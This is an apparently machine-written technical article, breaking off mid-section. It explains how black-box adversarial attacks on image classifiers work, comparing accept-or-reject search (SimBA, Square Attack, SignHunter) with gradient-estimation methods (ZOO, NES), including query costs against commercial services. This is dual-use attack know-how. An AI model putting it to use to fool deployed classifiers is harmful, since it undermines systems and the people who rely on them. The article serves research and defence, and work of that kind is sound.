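# Accept-or-reject rules and graded updates in black-box adversarial attacks

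## What does a black-box attacker see, and what must it decide?

A black-box adversarial attack makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer by slightly altering its input, with no knowledge of the model beyond the answers it returns. In most of the research the model is an image classifier, which takes a picture's pixel values and assigns the picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker submits an altered picture, reads the reply and alters the picture again, repeating this until the classifier errs or the attacker gives up. Each submission and its reply make up one query, and queries are the attacker's main cost. In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020), Li, Ji and colleagues give the price of Google's image-recognition service as $1.50 per 1,000 queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) puts the cost of some earlier attacks at up to $150 per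 image.

After each reply, the attacker must decide what to do with the change it just tried. Under an accept-or-reject rule, it keeps the whole change if the reply is better than the last one and discards it otherwise. Under a graded update, it sets its next step according to how much the reply changed. The literature mostly calls these "random search" and "gradient estimation" (or "zero-order optimisation"), and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still sorts the common attacks by this distinction.

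### Scores, labels and budgets

A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers, the logits, and usually converts them into K probabilities that sum to one. Either set can serve as the scores, and the class with the highest score is the label. ImageNet, the dataset researchers use for most of these tests, has 1,000 classes, and a typical input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each of those numbers. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must find a useful direction in 150,528 dimensions by querying the model.

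An adversarial example is an altered input that is close to the original but that the model misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the model must return one particular wrong class.

The perturbation budget is a number that limits how far the altered image can be from the original. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Li and colleagues allow an L2 norm of up to 5 or an L-infinity norm of up to 0.05. These budgets allow quite different changes. Shifting every value of an ImageNet input by 0.05 stays within the L-infinity budget but gives an L2 norm of about 19. An L2 budget of 5 is enough to turn 25 colour values from zero to full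 brightness.

The attacker also needs a measure of progress, since for most of the attack the label stays correct. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, write the model as $\mathcal{M}$, its score for class $j$ as $\mathcal{M}_j$, and the attack loss as $f$:

$$f(x) = \mathcal{M}_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} \mathcal{M}_j(x)$$

Here $y$ is the true class. This margin loss is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", the loss is 0.50. The attack succeeds once the loss falls below zero. For a targeted attack on class $h$, the loss becomes $\max_{j \neq h} \mathcal{M}_j(x) - \mathcal{M}_h(x)$, the amount by which the target class trails the highest-scoring other class.

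### What each attacker sees

A score-based attacker receives scores with every reply, so it can compute $f$ when the reply covers the classes $f$ depends on. Real services often return only some of the scores. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) separate services that return every score from those that return only the top few, and note that Clarifai's models return at most 200 classes. They found only one published attack designed for a partial list. When they adapted a strong score-based attack to a setting where only the top class's confidence was visible, it clearly beat the earlier attack but did worse than an attack that used no scores, even though it had more information.

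A label-only attacker sees only the model's final decision, the predicted class, so the literature calls such attacks "hard-label" or "decision-based". *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the attacker has no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients or probabilities. As *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains, the label typically changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary or moves close to it. Anywhere else, the attacker gets the same label whether a change to the input was useful or not.

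For this reason, the two attackers usually start on opposite sides of the decision boundary. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) describes the score-based attacker as starting where the model is right and trying to cross the boundary while staying within the perturbation budget. The label-only attacker starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, perhaps one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. Because this attacker cannot compute the margin loss, it needs another quantity to reduce, such as the distance to the decision boundary, and must use queries to measure it.

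### One loop in three parts

Score-based and label-only attacks share a loop in which the attacker proposes a change, queries the model, decides, and repeats. Zheng and colleagues built 29 query-based attacks, of both types, from one set of components: a starting point, a query, a way of generating a perturbation, and a check on whether to accept it. For comparing decision rules, it is more useful to divide the loop into the direction the attacker proposes, the quantity it measures, and what it does with the measurement. Only the last of these is the decision rule, but the other two can considerably change the number of queries even when the rule stays fixed.

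Experiments by Li and colleagues show that how an attack proposes candidate perturbations affects its performance. They tested two versions of an attack, both using the same loss and accepting a candidate only if it lowered that loss. One version draws candidates uniformly at random, while the other counts which movements lowered the loss earlier and favours those. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, the version that keeps counts needed 668 queries on average and had a success rate of 84.8%, compared with 790 queries and 82.9% for the random version.

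The choice of loss can matter even more. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran Square Attack, an accept-or-reject attack that tries random square patches, on ResNet-50. It succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy, which here depends only on the true class's probability. They attribute the gap to how the freed probability spreads over hundreds of other classes when an attacker just lowers the true class's probability, which slows progress towards any one of them.

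We can therefore learn little about two attacks' decision rules by comparing the complete attacks if they also differ in what they propose or measure. Many published comparisons have this limitation.

### The two rules as formulas

Qin and colleagues give both rules in one notation, in the course of analysing a defence that adds random noise to queries. Let $x_t$ be the attacker's current input, $u$ the proposed direction and $\mu$ the probe size, so that the candidate is $x_t + \mu u$. The measurement is the same in both cases:

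$$h(x_t) = f(x_t + \mu u) - f(x_t)$$

Under the accept-or-reject rule the next input is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \mathbb{I}(h(x_t) < 0)\,\mu u\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Proj}$ maps an input outside the perturbation budget to the nearest point inside it. The attacker either applies the whole candidate step or leaves the input unchanged.

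Under the graded update the next input is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_t - \eta_t\,\frac{h(x_t)}{\mu}\,u\Big)$$

The fraction $h(x_t)/\mu$ estimates the local sensitivity, which is the change in loss per unit of movement along $u$. The attacker has to choose the factor $\eta_t$, which converts this sensitivity into a distance.

Suppose two candidates, A and B, have perpendicular directions of length 1. The probe size and $\eta_t$ are both 0.1. A lowers the loss by 0.001 and B lowers it by 0.1. Suppose also that the loss changes linearly over such short distances.

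| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss at the probe | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Fall per unit of movement | 0.01 | 1 |
| Distance moved, accept-or-reject | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distance moved, graded | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Fall in loss obtained, accept-or-reject | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Fall in loss obtained, graded | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The accept-or-reject attacker treats A and B alike. After both moves, it has lowered the loss by 0.101 and is 0.141 from where it began. The graded attacker has lowered the loss by almost exactly 0.100 and is 0.100 from the start. It has given up about 1% of the gain and kept 0.041 of L2 budget that the other attacker used on a nearly useless direction. Whether that saving helps depends on whether the attacker runs out of budget or queries first.

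Now suppose a candidate raises the loss by 0.1. The accept-or-reject attacker discards it and gains nothing from the query. The graded attacker uses the positive sign to choose the opposite direction, and moves 0.1 along $-u$ without another query.

An accept-or-reject attacker moves only to points it has queried (provided it applies the projection before the query), so it already knows the loss at its current point and needs one new query per candidate. A graded attacker generally moves to a point it has not queried, so it must query $f(x_t)$ before it can take the next difference, which makes two queries per step. Most graded attacks use more, because a single random direction is a poor guide to the gradient. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the common form, which averages over $m$ directions and takes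 $m + 1$ loss values per step.

The graded attacker must also choose $\eta_t$ well. If $\eta_t$ were 1 in the example, candidate B would produce a move of 1.0, ten times the probe distance, and the straight-line assumption might well fail over that distance. The accept-or-reject rule has no such constant, since $\mu$ is both its probe size and its step size. If every score were multiplied by ten, an accept-or-reject attacker would make the same choices, while the graded attacker's steps would become ten times as long.

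### How to count a win

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* lists three things to measure: how often the attack succeeds, how many queries it takes, and how large the final perturbation is. Since an attacker can trade one for another, researchers usually fix some and report the rest. Score-based studies tend to fix the perturbation budget and a query limit, then report the success rate and the mean or median number of queries. A label-only attack that begins from a misclassified input has misclassification from the start, so the informative figure is the perturbation size after a given number of queries, or the share of images on which it has shrunk below the budget.

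Success rates from different papers are often not comparable. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues (2021) point out that a "successful" attack can have to meet up to three conditions (a wrong label, a query limit, a perturbation limit) and that papers enforce different combinations of them. Papers also measure the length of an attack in different units. Tariolle and Yger set their limits in iterations, and one iteration of SimBA, which tries adding and then subtracting a preset pattern, uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Javeri and colleagues equate steps with queries in their theoretical analysis, although their estimator uses several queries per step.

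The mean number of queries over successful attacks is the most treacherous of the common figures, because an attack that fails on every difficult image drops those images from its own average. Li and colleagues, who warn that this mean "gives a false sense" for attacks with low success rates, report it next to a mean over all images in which each failure counts as the full 2,000-query limit. On the classifier VGG-16 with an L-infinity budget, the two means reverse the ranking:

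| Attack | Decision rule | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits-TD | Graded | 87.7% | 238 | 454 |
| Li and colleagues' attack | Accept-or-reject | 98.2% | 337 | 367 |

A reader with only the successes in view would call the graded attack almost a third cheaper. (The two attacks also propose different directions, so neither column settles which decision rule is better.)

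Medians taken only over successful attacks have the same fault. Tariolle and Yger improved the cross-entropy version of Square Attack by making it settle early on one wrong class, which raised its success rate from 85% to 98%. Its median query count also rose, from 335 to 756, because the additional successes took many queries.

Counting failures at the limit removes this bias but makes the result depend on the limit. Of the 454 queries counted for Bandits-TD, about 246 come from failures counted at 2,000 each, and a limit of 10,000 would have given any remaining failures five times the weight. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that the median under this convention equals the limit whenever fewer than half the attacks succeed. A curve of success rate against number of queries avoids most of these problems because it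 shows the share of images successfully attacked at every limit up to the largest one tested. Both Li and colleagues and Tariolle and Yger plot such a curve.

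## How do attacks that only accept or reject a change work when scores are visible?

SimBA, the attack from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, is about as plain as an accept-or-reject attack can be, and its code takes fewer than 20 lines. The attacker starts with an image $x$, its correct class, a step size $\mu$ and a set $Q$ of directions in which to change the image. The directions are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. The attack loss is just the model's probability for the true class. The procedure runs as follows:

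1. Set the total change $\delta$ to zero, query $x$ and store the true class's probability.
2. Stop if the true class no longer has the highest probability.
3. Pick a random direction $q$ from $Q$ and remove it from $Q$.
4. Query $x + \delta + \mu q$. If the true class's probability is below the stored one, add $\mu q$ to $\delta$, store the new probability and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise query $x + \delta - \mu q$ and apply the same test, this time subtracting $\mu q$ from $\delta$ if the candidate passes.
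6. If neither candidate passes, leave $\delta$ and the stored probability as they are. Go back to step 2.

The simplest choice for $Q$ has one direction for each colour value of each pixel, so each step makes one pixel slightly more or less red, green or blue. The alternative is a set of wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, from broad, gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Each step then changes the whole image very slightly. The attacker starts with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried all the available ones.

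Suppose a model gives a photograph 0.52 for "cat", the true class, and 0.38 for "dog". With a step size of 0.2, the first four directions might go like this (the scores are invented):

| Direction | "Cat" after plus | "Cat" after minus | Decision | Stored score | Queries so far | L2 norm of $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |
| $q_1$ | 0.49 | not tried | keep plus | 0.49 | 2 | 0.20 |
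| $q_2$ | 0.50 | 0.47 | keep minus | 0.47 | 4 | 0.28 |
| $q_3$ | 0.48 | 0.49 | discard | 0.47 | 6 | 0.28 |
| $q_4$ | 0.42 | not tried | keep plus | 0.42 | 7 | 0.35 |

Adding $q_2$ gives a score of 0.50. This is lower than the original 0.52, but the attacker rejects the change because the latest stored score is 0.49. The third direction uses two queries and changes nothing. After the fourth, "dog" has a score of 0.44 and overtakes "cat", so the attack ends.

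### How far SimBA moves, and how often a direction helps

The last column of the table follows from the directions being orthonormal. After $T$ directions the total change is

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is $\mu$, $-\mu$ or, for a discarded direction, 0. Squaring the length of this sum produces a term for every pair of directions. The terms for two different directions vanish because the directions are perpendicular, and each direction paired with itself gives 1, so

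$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \le T\mu^2, \qquad \|\delta_T\|_2 \le \mu\sqrt{T}$$

The bound equals the actual norm if the attacker discards nothing. In the example, the bound is 0.40 but the actual norm is 0.35 because one of the four directions failed. At a step size of 0.2, which the paper uses in its ImageNet experiments, an attacker can take 625 steps before the L2 norm reaches 5. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same norm, but each achieves less.

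The plus-or-minus scheme relies on the loss being roughly linear over one step, so that either adding or subtracting a direction lowers it. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier. Adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of low-frequency wave directions, but only 73% of single-pixel directions. The average drop was roughly proportional to the step size for both sets, and was larger for the waves at the same step size.

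These percentages partly explain the 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update reported for SimBA. If plus and minus are equally likely to be the sign that works, a low-frequency direction takes 1.51 queries on average and a pixel direction takes 1.64. The gap is wider per step taken, at about 1.5 queries for low-frequency directions and 2.2 for pixel directions. However, the low-frequency set may contain no successful perturbation for some images.

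Since the test only compares two numbers, an attacker can run SimBA with almost any score that tracks the attack's progress. Google's image-recognition service, for example, returns a list of top concepts rather than a probability for every class. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* therefore used the highest probability among the image's three original top concepts as the loss. Within 5,000 queries, the attack removed all three from the top of the list for about 70% of 50 images.

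### Square Attack: large steps that later steps can overwrite

SimBA moves away from the original image in many small steps, whereas *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the whole perturbation budget from the first query onwards. In the L-infinity version, where each value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it shifts each of the three colours by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, are especially sensitive to such stripes. On one version of VGG-16, the stripes alone fooled the network for at least half of the images.

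The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, chooses $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random for each colour, and adds that amount to every pixel in the square. Each time, it clips any values outside the budget or the valid pixel range and queries the model with the result. If the margin loss is lower than the best so far, it keeps the new image; otherwise it goes back to the old one. Unlike SimBA's attacker, it doesn't try the opposite sign when a change fails.

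Adding twice the budget moves a colour value to the top of its allowed range, regardless of how earlier squares changed it. For example, if a value was 0.50 in the original image and $\epsilon = 0.05$, its allowed range is 0.45 to 0.55. If the value is now 0.45, adding 0.10 brings it to 0.55. If it is already 0.55, adding 0.10 brings it to 0.65, and clipping returns it to 0.55. If the sign is negative, the new square sets the value to the bottom of its range instead.

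The shape of a change matters because the network's first layer applies filters to the image. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels has 16 positions inside a 6-by-6 square, but only 14 inside a 4-by-9 rectangle and 10 inside a 3-by-12 one, although all three shapes contain 36 pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, no other shape holds more complete filter positions than the square. A square can therefore greatly change the first layer's output at more places.

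The squares shrink as the attack goes on. At first each one covers 5% of the image, which is 50 by 50 pixels on an ImageNet input of 224 by 224. In an attack of 10,000 iterations, the attacker halves this fraction after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, ending with squares of 3 by 3 pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare this with the way gradient-based methods reduce their step size. But the schedule depends only on the iteration number, not on how much each square lowers the loss, so the decision rule remains accept-or-reject.

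An L2 budget needs a different kind of step, because changing one part of the image leaves less of the budget for the rest. The attacker picks two square windows, erases the existing change in one, and uses the freed budget to add a pattern with two centres of opposite sign in the other. The total L2 norm stays exactly at the budget before clipping to valid pixel values. The attacker tests the removal and the addition together with one query, then keeps or discards both.

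Square Attack can correct earlier mistakes by overwriting them. A change that lowers the loss early on may raise it later, once other changes have altered the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA can't undo such a step. SimBA removes each direction from its set after one trial, and all the later directions are perpendicular to it, so no combination of them can cancel the step. With single-pixel directions, for example, a red value raised by 0.2 stays raised until the attack ends. In Square Attack, any later square that covers the pixel can reverse the change, as long as the whole candidate lowers the loss.

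SimBA's norm bound also depends on its inability to go back. Because no two steps overlap, the squared norm of the total change is the sum of the squared step sizes. Square Attack enforces its budget directly, so its steps can overlap. However, a new square can overwrite useful earlier changes along with bad ones, and the attacker sees only the net effect.

### SignHunter: flipping blocks of signs

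Square Attack chooses its squares at random. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, use the same kind of accept-or-reject test in a systematic search. If the loss is linear, the best change within an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient there. An attacker therefore needs only the signs of the gradient, not its magnitudes, and their attack, SignHunter, searches for those signs.

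The attacker guesses a sign for every value in the image, such as all pluses, and then flips all the signs at once. Next it flips each half in turn, then each quarter, and so on down to single values. After each flip, it queries the model with the image, shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its current sign. If the result is at least as good as the best so far, the attacker keeps the flip. Otherwise, it flips the block back.

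Let $s_i$ be the current sign for value $i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the attack loss for that value. If the loss is close to linear, the signs together change it by $\epsilon\sum_i s_i g_i$. This sum is separable, meaning that each value contributes its own term regardless of the others. Flipping a block $B$ reverses only the terms in that block, and so changes the loss by

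$$-2\epsilon \sum_{i \in B} s_i g_i$$

If the loss goes up, the sum over the block must have been negative, so the old signs were already lowering the loss. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe this as a majority vote among the values in the block, weighted by the size of their gradients.

In one example, the vote works perfectly. Eight values have gradients of equal size, and the starting signs are right for the first four and wrong for the last four. The right signs lower the loss by 4 units and the wrong ones raise it by 4, so the total change is zero. Flipping all eight also gives zero, and SignHunter keeps a flip that leaves the loss unchanged. Flipping the first four then makes all eight signs right and lowers the loss by 8. The attacker finds all the signs in three queries, whereas flipping one value at a time would take nine.

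Real gradients are less regular, so a block may still contain many wrong signs after the attacker accepts its flip, and the attacker can correct them only when it reaches smaller blocks. A complete search of a 150,528-value input takes 524,287 flips. With 10,000 queries, the attacker can test all the blocks of 37 values and some of the blocks at the next smaller size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete search does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that uses the model's true gradient, as long as the linear approximation is good. In their experiments, SignHunter usually succeeded long before the search was complete.

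Both SignHunter and the L-infinity Square Attack test changes as large as the budget allows. Changes this large are a poor measure of local sensitivity, because the loss may curve considerably over that distance. This matters less to an accept-or-reject attacker, who only needs to know whether the candidate is better. If the loss isn't linear, a test may give the wrong sign for the gradient, but the attacker still rejects any flip that makes the result worse. Any candidate tested may also be a successful adversarial example, so the attack can end on any query.

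SignHunter's weakness is that it always changes every value by the same amount. With an L2 budget of 3 on a 28-by-28 greyscale image, it must shift all 784 pixels by about 0.1 each. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note that an attacker using a graded method could instead change ten pixels by 0.9 each within the same budget, or concentrate the change wherever the loss is most sensitive.

### Does a rejected candidate waste a query?

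*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the main argument against attacks such as SimBA and Square Attack. These attacks try random changes that contain no information about the gradient, so the attacker rejects many of them and makes no use of the rejected ones, "resulting in many wasted queries".

The second half of this complaint doesn't apply to SignHunter. When the attacker rejects a flip, it learns that the block's old signs were better on balance, which is as useful as learning that the new ones are better. SimBA's attacker also uses its rejections. If adding a step along a direction fails, it tries subtracting the step instead. If both fail, it learns that the loss is flat or curves upwards along that direction, and it doesn't try that direction again.

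The criticism that accept-or-reject rules waste information applies to Square Attack, which draws each new square without using what rejected squares revealed. The criticism gets stronger as rejections become more common. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.29 bits on average if one candidate in 20 passes. An attacker who rejects almost every candidate near the end of a difficult attack therefore learns little from each query.

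An attack can use an accept-or-reject rule and still remember earlier results. Li and colleagues' attack keeps counts of the movements that lowered the loss, and it needed fewer queries than its random version with exactly the same test. The first half of the complaint, that random candidates ignore the gradient, also concerns how the attacker proposes candidates rather than the decision rule. The attacker can propose better candidates by using a surrogate, its own model that does a similar task to the target. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, it can compute the surrogate's gradient without querying the target, and two models trained for the same task often have similar gradients.

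*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions* proposes SWITCH, an attack that uses the surrogate's gradient as its candidate direction. The attacker queries a step along it and keeps the step if the target model's loss doesn't get worse. Otherwise, the attacker queries a step in the opposite direction and moves to the better of the two points. This is close to SimBA's plus-then-minus test, except that SWITCH still moves when both points are worse than the current one. In that case, an extended version uses about 50 more queries to estimate a gradient from random directions, then follows the estimate.

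The paper also measured what happens if the attacker reverses a failed step without testing the reverse first. On images from TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the reversed step gave a better result than the failed one about 70% to 74% of the time, but it improved on the point before the failed step only 44% to 53% of the time. If plus and minus are equally likely to work, SimBA's figures imply that minus succeeds after a failed plus about 96% of the time for low-frequency directions, but only 57% of the time for pixel directions. Because a rejection is good evidence about the opposite direction for low-frequency changes but weak evidence for pixel changes, it is worth using a second query to test the reverse.

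Reversing direction after a failed step worked better than ignoring the failure, even though the attacker did not test the reversed step. In L2 attacks on DenseNet-121, an attacker who always followed the surrogate succeeded on 96.9% of images with an average of 119 queries, while one who reversed after each failed step succeeded on 99.6% with an average of 30. Reversing worked less well with an L-infinity budget, where it succeeded on only 73% to 87% of images, depending on the target model, compared with more than 99% for Square Attack. One likely reason is that the surrogate gives the attacker only one line to move along at each point, so an attacker who gets stuck has no new random candidates to try.

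Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, rely less on the surrogate and keep SimBA's test unchanged. In their SimBA+, the attacker picks a pixel value with a probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there. It spreads the change over neighbouring pixels with a smooth, bell-shaped pattern, then tries plus and minus as before, so the target model's replies still determine the sign. Since neighbouring patterns overlap, the directions are no longer perpendicular and the $\mu\sqrt{T}$ bound no longer holds, so the attacker has to rescale any change that exceeds the budget.

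Across five ImageNet classifiers, SimBA+ needed 14% to 19% fewer queries per successful attack than SimBA, and its success rates were equal or slightly higher. Yang and colleagues gave the SimBA baseline the same smoothing, so the reduction comes from the choice of pixels.

Larger candidate changes helped much more. In SimBA++, the attacker regularly interrupts the pixel search to run a ten-step attack on the surrogate alone, then submits the result to the target model as one candidate. This reduced the average number of queries on the Inception-v3 classifier from 725 to 296. Attacks on the surrogate alone are unreliable, fooling the same classifier for only 49% of images, but the acceptance test makes them safe to try because a bad candidate uses one query and leaves the image unchanged.

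Yang and colleagues' final version, LeBA, also trains the surrogate during the attack, using the results of the pixel search whether or not the candidate was accepted. For each query, they record the change to the image and the resulting change in the log of the true class's probability, then adjust the surrogate until its gradient predicts similar changes. This lowered the average number of queries on Inception-v3 from 296 to 244. LeBA therefore uses the size of each response, as a graded attack does, but only to improve later proposals. It still accepts or rejects each candidate whole. None of these query counts includes the computation needed to train the surrogate initially, which Andriushchenko and colleagues consider particularly large for ImageNet-scale models.

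## How do graded attacks turn score differences into steps?

To measure local sensitivity, a graded attacker divides the change in loss by the probe size. This ratio is a finite difference. With the same symbols as in the graded update and a direction $u$ of length 1, the one-sided version is

$$\frac{f(x + \mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}$$

The two-sided version probes both ways along the same line:

$$\frac{f(x + \mu u) - f(x - \mu u)}{2\mu}$$

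One-sided and two-sided differences each take two queries for a single direction. Over $m$ directions, the one-sided version takes $m + 1$ queries instead of $2m$, because the attacker can reuse $f(x)$.

Suppose the loss after moving a distance $t$ along $u$ is $0.5 - 0.8t + 2t^2 + 10t^3$, so the true sensitivity at the current image is $-0.8$. The loss is 0.500 at the current image, 0.450 at $t = 0.1$, and 0.590 at $t = -0.1$. The one-sided estimate is $(0.450 - 0.500)/0.1 = -0.5$, and the two-sided estimate is $(0.450 - 0.590)/0.2 = -0.7$. Both differ from $-0.8$ because the loss curves between the points.

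### Choosing the probe size

Near the current image, the loss is approximately

$$f(x + \mu u) \approx f(x) + \mu s + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 c$$

where $s$ is the local sensitivity and $c$ the curvature. Subtracting $f(x)$ and dividing by $\mu$ leaves an error of about $\mu c/2$. In the two-sided version the curvature term is the same at both points and cancels, leaving an error proportional to $\mu^2$. A smaller probe therefore helps both versions, and helps the two-sided one faster.

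However, a smaller probe also changes the scores less, so rounding or noise can hide the change. The table repeats the example with exact scores and with scores rounded to three decimals.

| Probe size | One-sided, exact | Two-sided, exact | One-sided, rounded | Two-sided, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.500 | −0.700 | −0.500 | −0.700 |
| 0.01 | −0.779 | −0.799 | −0.800 | −0.800 |
| 0.001 | −0.798 | −0.800 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
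| 0.0001 | −0.800 | −0.800 | 0 | 0 |

With rounded scores, the smallest probe gives no information at all, since the model returns 0.500 at every point.

If each score can be wrong by up to $e$, the one-sided estimate can be wrong by up to $2e/\mu$ on top of the curvature error. The sum $\mu c/2 + 2e/\mu$ is smallest when $\mu = 2\sqrt{e/c}$. In the example, $c$ is 4 and $e$ is 0.0005, so the best probe size is about 0.022. A real attacker doesn't know the curvature and usually finds a workable probe size by trial. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that if the probe is too small, the difference may reflect the system's noise instead of the slope.

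A good estimate along one direction still gives no information about the others. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. Estimating one gradient by measuring each value separately takes 268,204 queries with one-sided differences and 536,406 with two-sided ones.

The attacker can instead measure the slope along a few random directions and average the resulting gradient estimates. For one random direction $u$ in $d$ dimensions with measured slope $s$, the estimate $d \cdot s \cdot u$ equals the gradient $g$ on average, but its expected squared error is $(d - 1)\|g\|^2$, even with an infinitely small probe and exact scores. Averaging over $m$ independent directions divides that error by $m$. With a few dozen directions and hundreds of thousands of dimensions, this sampling error is usually far larger than the error from curvature, which probably explains why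 Liu and colleagues describe the overall errors of one-sided and two-sided estimates as similar.

### ZOO: one colour value at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tests individual colour values and updates the image without first estimating the full gradient. The attacker picks a value at random, queries the image with that value raised and then lowered by 0.0001, and changes the value according to the difference between the two scores. In practice, the attacker handles 128 values at a time, which takes 256 queries per iteration.

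In ZOO, the attacker has no fixed perturbation budget and minimises the squared L2 distance from the original image plus a constant times a margin loss. Chen and colleagues compute the margin loss from the logarithms of the class probabilities because a well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class.

The measured slopes set the direction of the step. For its length, Chen and colleagues tried two rules. The first is Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. For each colour value, the attacker keeps a running average of past slopes, $\hat{M}$, and another of their squares, $\hat{v}$, both corrected for having started at zero. It then moves the value by

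$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat{M}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}}$$

On the first visit to a value, $\hat{M}$ is the slope and $\hat{v}$ is its square, so the attacker moves the value by $\eta$, however steep the slope. On later visits, the size of the move also depends on past slopes. With ZOO's settings, a slope of 1 followed by a slope of 0.1 gives a second move of $0.74\eta$, while a slope of 1 followed by a slope of $-1$ gives a second move of only $0.05\eta$. Multiplying every slope by ten would not change any of these moves, so ZOO with Adam is not sensitive to the scale of the scores, unlike the basic graded update.

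The second rule is Newton's method, which also uses curvature. The attacker can estimate curvature from the two queries it has already made and the loss at the current image:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{f(x + \mu u) - 2f(x) + f(x - \mu u)}{\mu^2}$$

If the curvature is positive, the attacker moves by $-\eta$ times the slope divided by the curvature, so the step is longer when the slope is steeper and shorter when the curvature is stronger. For example, with a slope of $-0.8$ and a curvature of 4, the attacker moves forward by $0.2\eta$. If the curvature isn't positive, the attacker moves by $-\eta$ times the slope.

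Newton's method is closer to a graded update, but Chen and colleagues found that Adam was usually faster and produced smaller perturbations. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR10, a dataset of 32-by-32 images, both methods succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 norm of 0.20 for Adam and 0.24 for Newton's method. Noise in the curvature estimate that Newton's method uses may be one reason. At ZOO's probe size, an error of one ten-millionth in each score can change that estimate by 40.

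For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues reduced the number of values to measure. The attacker searches for a 32-by-32 pattern, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it to the size of the image. On harder images, the attacker moves on to finer patterns and measures more often in the regions it has already changed most. This "importance sampling" determines which values the attacker tries, while Adam still determines how far each one moves. In a test on one difficult image, where the attacker had to change the classification from "bagel" to "grand piano", importance sampling reduced the iterations needed for the first success from 17,403 to 15,227, which still took about 3.9 million queries. Untargeted attacks on 150 images succeeded 88.9% of the time, with a limit of 384,000 queries for the slope estimates.

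### NES: averaging over random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced this cost by changing all the values at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, draws random directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ whose entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It queries the image shifted both ways along each direction and computes

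$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x - \mu u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The average weights each direction by how much the loss changes along it. The attacker uses a probe size of 0.001 and 25 directions, so each estimate takes 50 queries regardless of image size.

Querying in opposite pairs reduces the noise in the single-query estimate, $f(x + \mu u)\,u/\mu$, which is right on average but very erratic. With a loss of 0.5 and a probe size of 0.001, the single-query formula multiplies $u$ by about 500. If the loss falls at a rate of 0.8 along $u$, that slope is the useful information, but it changes the factor by only 0.8. Subtracting the loss at the opposite point cancels the 500 and leaves the part that depends on the slope.

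NES then discards most of what it has measured. In an L-infinity attack, the next image is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat{g})\big)$$

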